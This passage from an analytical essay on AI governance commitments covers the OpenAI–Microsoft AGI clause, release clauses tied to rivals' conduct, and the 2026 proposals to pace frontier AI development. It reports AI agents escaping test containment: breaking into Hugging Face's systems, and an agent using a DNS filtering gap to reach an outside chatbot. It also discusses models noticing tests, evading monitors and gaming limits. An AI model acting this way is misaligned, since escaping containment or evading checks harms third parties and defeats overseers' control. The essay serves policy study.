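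This left the decision to OpenAI, which stood to gain from declaring AGI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was 20 percent, according to press reports, or roughly $2.6 billion of the approximately $13 billion OpenAI took in during 2025. OpenAI could have hoped to keep that yearly share by declaring AGI. It would also have withheld its best models from Microsoft, which sells competing products. Microsoft had an equally strong reason to dispute any declaration. The Charter's definition would not have settled the dispute, because people can disagree about which work is economically valuable and what counts as outperforming humans at it.

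In December 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition of AGI the year before. According to a timeline on the blog monkfrom.earth, they defined it as a system able to generate roughly $100 billion in profits. WIRED reported in 2025 that this was an additional test, that Microsoft had to agree OpenAI had passed it, and that OpenAI's board could still declare AGI under the Charter's definition.

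Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it doesn't show how capable a system is. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising and subscriptions with a system far short of human ability, while a newly trained system that outperformed almost everyone might have earned nothing yet. The $100 billion threshold also left room for dispute, because the test concerned what a system could earn, which someone would have to forecast. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year at the time, so the profit test made the trigger clearer but also moved it further into the future.

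The companies rewrote the clause in October 2025, when OpenAI was reorganising its business and needed Microsoft's consent. Edwards (2025) reported in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* that independent experts would now verify any declaration of AGI. The deal valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion.

| Terms | Who decided that OpenAI had reached AGI | What would change |
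|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence would not cover the AGI system |
| Profit test, agreed in 2023 | OpenAI, with Microsoft's approval | Microsoft would lose rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to verification by an expert panel | Revenue sharing and Microsoft's rights to research methods would end |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

The panel corrected an obvious fault, since neither company could now decide alone whether OpenAI had reached AGI. But the panel could only review a declaration that OpenAI had already made, so it could have rejected a premature one but could not have made OpenAI declare AGI when a system qualified.

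The companies also made less depend on the panel's decision about AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to research methods would end in 2030 even if the panel had not verified AGI, according to the text quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within a computing limit well above what the largest systems then used.

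On 27 February 2026, the two companies said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later they removed AGI from the agreement. OpenAI's revenue payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to the new terms as quoted by monkfrom.earth.

The clause never took effect, and it became less important with each revision. Both companies had reasons to get rid of it. As models improved, a dispute over the definition became more likely, and neither side could predict how a court or panel would rule. Investors in OpenAI also wanted to know how much of its future revenue would go to Microsoft. Replacing the definition with a fixed date gave everyone more certainty, so both companies could benefit from the change.

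The public was supposed to benefit from the original exclusion but had no part in the negotiations. Only two companies had to agree to change the terms, whereas Enel would have had to persuade many bondholders to give up their extra interest. The change was not necessarily bad for safety, since the clause governed ownership, required no safeguards, and gave OpenAI a financial reason to exaggerate its progress and Microsoft one to play it down. But if a safety commitment used the same definition of AGI, the parties would be tempted to renegotiate it too as the trigger came closer.

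### Adjusting safeguards to a rival's

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help cause severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

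A section on "marginal risk" deals with a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on these conditions:

- It must be able to "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
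- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than those in the naval treaties of the 1930s, which let a government cite a rival's shipbuilding without proving it. The public notice matters most, because it would let outsiders see and criticise the change. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. No outsider has to confirm what the rival did or agree that the overall risk is unchanged.

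The test of overall risk can let one company greatly increase its own contribution to that risk. Suppose a rival's poorly guarded model creates a 2 percent chance of severe harm each year, and OpenAI's model adds 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards or 0.3 with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards would triple OpenAI's contribution but raise the total only from 2.1 to 2.3 percent, an increase OpenAI might consider too small to be meaningful. If six developers each did the same, they would together add 1.2 points, more than half the risk from the rival's model.

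The requirement to stay above the rival sets a low minimum. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI stood at 80 when a rival released a model at 20, this condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 21. Other companies with the same clause could also drop to just above the rival's score.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this section. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on which rival models have crossed the thresholds and what is publicly known about their safeguards. This is part of an ordinary release decision and does not require rigorous confirmation or a special announcement, so a reader might never learn how much a rival's conduct influenced the result.

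Other companies' releases have less effect on the capability thresholds themselves. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays fixed however many dangerous models other companies release. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the tools available at the time, each new release would make the next model look less dangerous.

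Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the adjustment provision from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI. A post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made the more basic objection that the framework leaves the required level of assurance so open that it "isn't much of a commitment". If OpenAI has not stated how much protection is enough, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has lowered the requirement.

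OpenAI can also rewrite the framework without a rival doing anything first. It did so in April 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion and said other policies would cover it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasons unconvincing.

### The framework's first Critical model

The April 2025 version still seems to be in force. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was working on a replacement, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI's safety announcements from early October to 9 November did not include a new version.

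The rewrite followed two events. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped their containment systems and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Then early evidence suggested that a different model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capability. For that level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

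OpenAI had not published an update by then, but it did slow down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. New monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI did not halt development altogether, since it continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. It could argue, however, that those controls were the safeguards the framework called for.

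On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model to do so. OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough for release and did not invoke the adjustment provision. In tests of attempts to get round its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection were meant to catch some of the requests that got through. OpenAI had not set a refusal rate in its framework in advance, so readers could see that Astra's safeguards were stronger than the earlier model's but not whether they met a fixed standard.

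This is some evidence that OpenAI will accept delay and expense without waiting for its rivals. The evidence is limited because the delay lasted only weeks and OpenAI had just had a serious security failure, which gave it its own reasons to act. OpenAI may never have needed the adjustment provision, or it may have taken rivals' models into account in its ordinary judgment about whether the safeguards were sufficient.

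OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has more legal weight. It describes how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. It has no provision for lowering safeguards because of a rival's conduct. It also covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the remaining risk from a model is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards or keep the model off the market. OpenAI must publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

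OpenAI continues to use its voluntary Preparedness Framework alongside this legal framework, so lowering a safeguard under the voluntary framework would not excuse the company from the legal one. However, OpenAI still assesses the risk and decides how much is acceptable.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* warned that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and said that Google's own adoption might depend on whether other organisations did something similar. This is looser than OpenAI's provision. It does not require a dangerous release to happen first, and Google did not promise to prove anything about its rivals, announce a change or keep its safeguards stronger than those of the least careful rival.

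Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, has a similar effect because its most serious category is for models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. A Meta model could therefore leave the category if a competitor released one that gave the same help, even though Meta had not relaxed any rule. OpenAI drew on Meta's framework when it chose which risks to track, but it avoided this effect by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

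xAI, now part of SpaceX, used a fixed number in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. Its models were supposed to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with biological or chemical weapons, on the company's own tests. A competitor's weak safeguards do not alter that figure. Outsiders can also understand it more easily than a promise to reduce risk sufficiently. But xAI chose both the limit and the questions, and a fixed limit does not become stricter as models become more capable, although each wrong answer may then do more harm.

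### Whether one company's restraint reduces the risk

Critics of release clauses argue that they let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. A clause may affect a company that never uses it, because staff who want a longer test or a stronger safeguard have to justify it to colleagues who can point to a competitor's release. A careless company also has less to fear from a scandal if its rivals respond by lowering their standards toward its own.

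The developers reply, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unilateral promise, that restraint by one company achieves little. The legal website Lawfare takes the same view of a pause by a single laboratory. Developers who believe this should want rules that apply to all of them, and to some extent they have asked for them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, called for collective action by the leading laboratories combined with government intervention. The Information had reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for government reviews to cover rivals such as Meta and SpaceX's AI business. The two leaders may sincerely want this, but they would also gain if competitors behind them faced the same burdens.

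The reply is a better argument against one company pausing alone than against keeping safeguards on a finished model, because a company that stops training may lose its lead and its influence over what happens next, whereas one that keeps blocking requests for help with weapons loses some customers and computing power but can still develop its next model.

Those safeguards still do some good if some of the people they block would not get the same help elsewhere. Suppose they block 100 people who try to misuse OpenAI's model. If all 100 would get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, the safeguards prevent no misuse. If 30 would give up because they don't know about the other model, can't run it or find it less capable, the safeguards still stop those 30. A novice is more likely to give up than a well-funded criminal group. OpenAI would need evidence about what blocked people would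 do before it could conclude that weaker safeguards would not add to the overall risk.

Attackers' ability to switch to a rival's model does not matter when the model itself causes the harm. OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and there was no human attacker who could have used a rival's model instead. If a rival's model might also break into other companies' computers, it adds to the danger from OpenAI's models. A careless rival is therefore no reason for OpenAI to weaken the controls on its own models, but the adjustment provision covers all the safeguards in a category, including those against a model acting on its own.

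## The 2026 proposals to limit the pace of AI development

Between September and December 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits on how fast AI companies make their models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. They called this pacing. OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on a score that none of their models will exceed until people can monitor AI better. Anthropic's chief executive wants a law that makes companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

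Neither proposal had become an industry-wide rule by early December. Anthropic had adopted a much shorter wait and postponed a large training run, and OpenAI had twice paused some of its training.

### Why both companies called for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of models, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could hijack computers across the whole internet.

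He thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models are worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first proposal, on outside evaluators. He noted that some useful kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and would need government support.

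OpenAI's leaders also discussed slowing down. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in early September that laboratories might have to do so as monitoring became less reliable, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*. At a staff meeting that week, Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause alongside rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

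### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to look up information inside a sealed test environment. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot outside the environment. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The source is 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on OpenAI's announcement.

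OpenAI closed the gap and paused the training and testing of its newest models and any use of them with outside tools. It abandoned the training run in question and planned a new one with more work on alignment, because penalising escape attempts during training had not been enough to prevent them. Customers could use ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products as usual.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI considered the escape less serious than the Hugging Face incident, yet it stopped its most valuable work over this fairly small failure. But the pause does not seem to have followed a rule set in advance. OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when the problem was fixed, so a rival could not have counted on it to do the same next time. OpenAI did say it might pause again.

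### Pachocki's common limits

In October, OpenAI promised concrete policy proposals for pacing "soon". The most specific idea came the next month from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should track how well a model predicts text, because most of its intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text.

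A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Its pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a test text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

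OpenAI measures loss on held-out code from its own systems. The loss figures below are Pachocki's. The last two columns follow from them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Stage | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
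| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki does not know what those capabilities will be. He expects safety checks to become less reliable at the same time, because more capable models are better at noticing when someone is testing them. He therefore proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

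Suppose they set the first limit at 0.72. A company that expected its next model to reach 0.71 could not go below 0.72 until the milestone was met. Loss falls fairly smoothly during pretraining, so the company could tell when it was nearing the limit. That is an advantage over tests of dangerous abilities, which usually come after a model has acquired those abilities.

Developers would need to agree quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures OpenAI published for 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, which is quick for a treaty, normally takes at least a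 year.

The acceleration itself is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Newer models also train on more code, which could improve their scores on a test made of code without making them much better at anything else.

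### What loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit. The most basic is that pretraining loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He compared OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

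| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

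Mowshowitz noticed the same gap in OpenAI's curve, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason through long problems and to act as agents. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of this progress.

Pachocki did say the limits should include other measurements, so this is an argument against using loss alone. Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining would lead companies to shift more effort to reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He has a point, since a model that learns from rewards can learn to cheat to get them, and the agent that escaped in September was trying to finish a task.

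How much a cap on loss would slow AI down depends on how fast models improve in other ways. Vladimir Ivanov estimated this for models that anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He fitted an equation to 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The equation uses a model's loss and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

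If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. A gain that now takes a year would take about 23 months. Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to closed models, and a cap would change the conditions he measured, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would spend more on everything else. Halving the speed could still be worthwhile, but a limit that developers have promised not to cross sounds as if it would stop progress rather than slow it.

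Ivanov's work eases the worry about code, because his result changed little whether he measured loss on web text, code or a mixture of other material.

### Comparing and manipulating the score

Companies cannot directly compare their average loss per token, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose Company A splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a total loss of 200, for an average of 0.80. Company B's model predicts the passage equally well, with the same total, but splits it into 300 tokens, so its average is 0.67. Under a limit of 0.70, Company B would have to stop while Company A could continue. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI and would look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is easy, and it is, because companies can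 divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

A common test is harder to find. Each company measures loss on its own code. According to Kaplan, outsiders can therefore compare how steeply two companies' loss curves fall, but not the losses themselves. The companies could use the same public text, but their models may already have been trained on it. A secret text would work only if an independent party kept it and ran the test inside each company.

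Kaplan's remaining objection is that a company can change its loss through the way it sets up training or formats the test. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit, a company close to the threshold would want a higher one so that it could continue development. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. An evaluator would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company could easily worsen its loss while hardly affecting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thought most other measures would be even easier to manipulate.

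Stein-Perlman also objected that a limit on trained models lets research into better methods continue. When the limit rises, or when another country steals the methods, the accumulated progress could arrive all at once. He would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

Kaplan proposes combining several measures instead. Companies would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other developers. The ability to evade monitoring is much closer than loss to the danger that Pachocki's limits are meant to address. Anthropic's own automated-research threshold is meant to measure AI's effect on research, which the company has found hard to do. Developers would also have to decide what happens when the measures give conflicting results. Loss is a single number and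 so is easier to write into an agreement, but developers would have to accept that it misses much of what makes a model capable.

### Limits relative to people

A week after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI published an essay by Altman and Brockman that included his idea in a broader proposal with two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how intelligent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

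Altman added in a separate statement that the limits could rise as people became more confident in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Raising the limits is reasonable if the safeguards really are better. But human capability is an odd basis for a limit, because better AI tools let people do more. If a chemist with an AI assistant counts as a more capable human, each new model could help justify a higher limit for the next one.

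Loss does not measure the gap between AI and people either. A model with a loss of 0.70 predicts OpenAI's code better than one with a loss of 0.76, but neither number shows how much better either model is than a programmer, or whether a programmer could still understand what it does. Altman and Brockman partly recognised this, since they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

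Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. Without a first limit, the proposal does not yet require anything of OpenAI. Altman has also called for governments to adopt shared standards, including at the UN Security Council in September, so he may expect them to fill in these details.

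### Anthropic's waiting period

On 30 November, the same day as OpenAI's essay, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines an American law. It would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside tests and accept embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block the training or use of a model whose risks were unacceptable. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

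The newest element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. When a company finished training a model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait before using that model to improve future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could increase it substantially. Amodei is targeting what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human understanding or intervention.

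If each model has to wait before it can help build the next, the wait limits the number of such generations per year. A wait of 90 days allows at most four, and a wait of 60 days allows six. The rule also has more effect as AI speeds up, without anyone having to measure the acceleration. If building a new generation takes six months, a wait of 14 days adds about 8 percent to the time. If it takes two weeks, the same wait doubles the time.

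Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version "as an experiment". During the wait, the company may not use any model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei said that the company might lengthen the wait, but he named no condition that would oblige it to. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier. If it improved its models through many small updates, it could argue that no single update advanced the frontier.

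The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that total does not show how serious the issues were.

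The six-week delay was a real restriction on Anthropic, whose competitors were still training, but investors did not seem troubled by it. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares were up about 8 percent early on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. If investors tolerate delays of this length, Anthropic has less reason to say that competition rules out longer ones.

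### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has modelled these measures. Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), gives its median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
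| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The legal estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that Anthropic's rule stays in use throughout the acceleration. The uncertainty around all these medians is large.

In the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect seems to be small because Anthropic's researchers did not stop working. They can spend the six weeks finding better methods, which the training run will use when it begins. A delay like this improves security much more than it slows AI development, if the company uses the time to work on security.

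Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's estimates, even the legal waiting period would provide less than half a year. The other parts of Amodei's proposal might add more delay, especially if the government used its power to block models, but he has not said how much he expects.

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If six more generations of Claude separate the present from a point of no return, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. This is an upper estimate for six generations, because he assumes that no progress happens during the waits. On the same assumption, the waits proposed for the law would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the time Amodei wanted. Lifland's figures are much lower, probably largely because older models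 and human researchers would keep working during each wait.

Häggström mainly objects that Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt them unless competitors have to do the same. Häggström believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei replies to this kind of argument that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". This is a kind of self-tightening commitment, but its trigger is a change of mind at Anthropic, which outsiders cannot observe.

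Lifland agrees with Amodei that a waiting period is promising, but he thinks many years are needed, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. He also prefers limits on computing power to Amodei's idea of blocking models that cross capability thresholds without adequate safeguards, because Amodei's approach would require officials to make contested judgements about safety each time.

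### Evaluators inside the company

A company could easily break a waiting period in secret. Outsiders would not know whether it had used a new model on day 5 to design its successor, but someone with access to its internal records might. Amodei presented embedded evaluators as the way to make any pacing commitment verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, including METR. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

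Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), argues that the comparison with banks fails. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic could send its evaluators home. He also doubts that the evaluators would remain independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator with the same skills and a fraction of the pay would eventually apply for one. If the AI industry paid evaluators as much as its own staff, they would depend on the companies they were judging. He cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, as an example of where this leads.

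METR's record at Anthropic so far is better than Karpf feared. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how much the company's research was accelerating, which a captured evaluator would have had little reason to do. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed that evaluators who have seen the evidence may still be unable to share it with the public. METR also has no power to make Anthropic wait 15 days, let alone 60. A law could provide both the right to share evidence and the power to impose a delay, and Amodei has asked for one.

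Karpf wrote before Anthropic announced the waiting period and the training delay. He objected more broadly that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. The later measures do burden Anthropic somewhat, but it can still revise them.

### What would tighten without a new decision

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What is automatic | What someone decides | What loosens it |
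|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | Proposed | Developers stop at the agreed limit | The limit, the milestone and whether developers have reached it | Better monitoring |
| Altman and Brockman's principles | Proposed | Nothing yet | The thresholds and the evidence of safety | Confidence in safeguards, greater human capability |
| Waiting period in law | Proposed | Each new frontier model starts a wait | Which models count, and any extension by the agency | No condition stated |
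| Anthropic's 14-day wait | In use as an experiment | Each new frontier model starts a wait | Which models count, the length and whether to continue | No condition stated |
| Anthropic's training delay | In effect until at least January | Nothing | Whether to extend it | Anthropic's satisfaction with safety and security |
| OpenAI's September pause | Carried out | Nothing | When to stop and resume | OpenAI's judgement that its controls are adequate |
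| Embedded evaluators | In use at Anthropic | Nothing | Their access and what they may publish | Not applicable |

Unlike the release clauses in Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework, the common limits would loosen in response to better safeguards, not a careless rival. If developers could not agree that the monitoring milestone had been met, the limit would presumably stay in place, much as the sanctions on Iran returned when the Security Council could not agree to keep them lifted.

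That stricter default would begin only after the developers agreed on a first limit. Until then, each can train whatever it likes. A company that expects to reach 0.70 before its rivals gains from a long negotiation, as Japan did in 1937 by delaying its answer on the size of naval guns. Pachocki proposed the limits for all frontier developers, but a company that refused to join could keep training. The others would then have to decide whether the commitment still applied to them.

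## What separates the clauses that held from those that did not

The pacing measures of 2026 are too recent to show whether companies will keep to them once doing so becomes expensive. Many older clauses have faced that test. Those that held usually cost little, or put the cost on somebody who had no power to cancel them.

### Twenty clauses compared

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | If nobody acts | Direction | Result |
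|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enel's bonds | Carbon intensity above target | Enel calculates, an outside verifier checks | Interest rises after the verifier's report | Tightens | Took effect |
| 1930 naval treaty, Article 21 | Threatening shipbuilding by an outside power | The party that wants more ships | Limits stay | Loosens | Took effect in 1936 |
| 1936 naval treaty, gun limit | No Japanese consent by April 1937 | Nobody | Limit rises | Loosens | Took effect in 1937 |
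| 1936 naval treaty, Article 25 | An oversized ship outside the treaty | Each party | Limits stay until a party gives notice | Loosens | Took effect in 1938 |
| Resolution 2231 | A complaint that Iran broke its commitments | Any participant in the deal | Sanctions return 30 days after a complaint | Tightens | Failed in 2020, took effect in 2025 without Russia and China |
| Montreal adjustments | Expert review at least every four years | All parties together | Existing cuts continue | Tightens in practice | Took effect repeatedly |
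| Paris pledges | A deadline every five years | Each government | Old pledge stays | Tightens | Mostly late, with small improvements |
| Swiss CO2 levy | Heating emissions above target | Federal Council, by rules set in advance | Levy rises | Tightens | Took effect until it reached its ceiling |
| British fuel duty escalator | Each year's Budget | Chancellor and Parliament | Duty stays the same in pence | Tightens | Took effect until 1999, then dropped |
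| British fuel stabiliser | Oil below a trigger price | Chancellor | Duty stays frozen | Tightens | Overridden in 2015 |
| End of Britain's 5-pence fuel duty cut | Twelve months pass | Chancellor | Duty rises | Tightens | Overridden six times |
| Top Runner | Review of the best product on sale | Ministry and its committee | Old target stays | Tightens | Took effect repeatedly |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic cannot rule out dangerous weapons capability | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards apply | Tightens | Took effect in 2025, after Anthropic narrowed them |
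| Anthropic's promise to pause alone | Its models outrun its safeguards | Anthropic | Training stops, on paper | Tightens | Rewritten beforehand |
| Anthropic's automated-research threshold | AI doubles the rate of progress | Anthropic | Existing safeguards stay | Tightens | Rewritten beforehand, then met with lighter duties |
| Anthropic's clauses about competitors | A clear lead, or careful rivals | Anthropic | No duty to delay | Both | Never tested |
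| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | A careful rival close to AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI keeps competing | Tightens | Never tested |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI clause | OpenAI reaches AGI | OpenAI, later with an expert panel | Microsoft keeps its rights | Neither | Rewritten beforehand |
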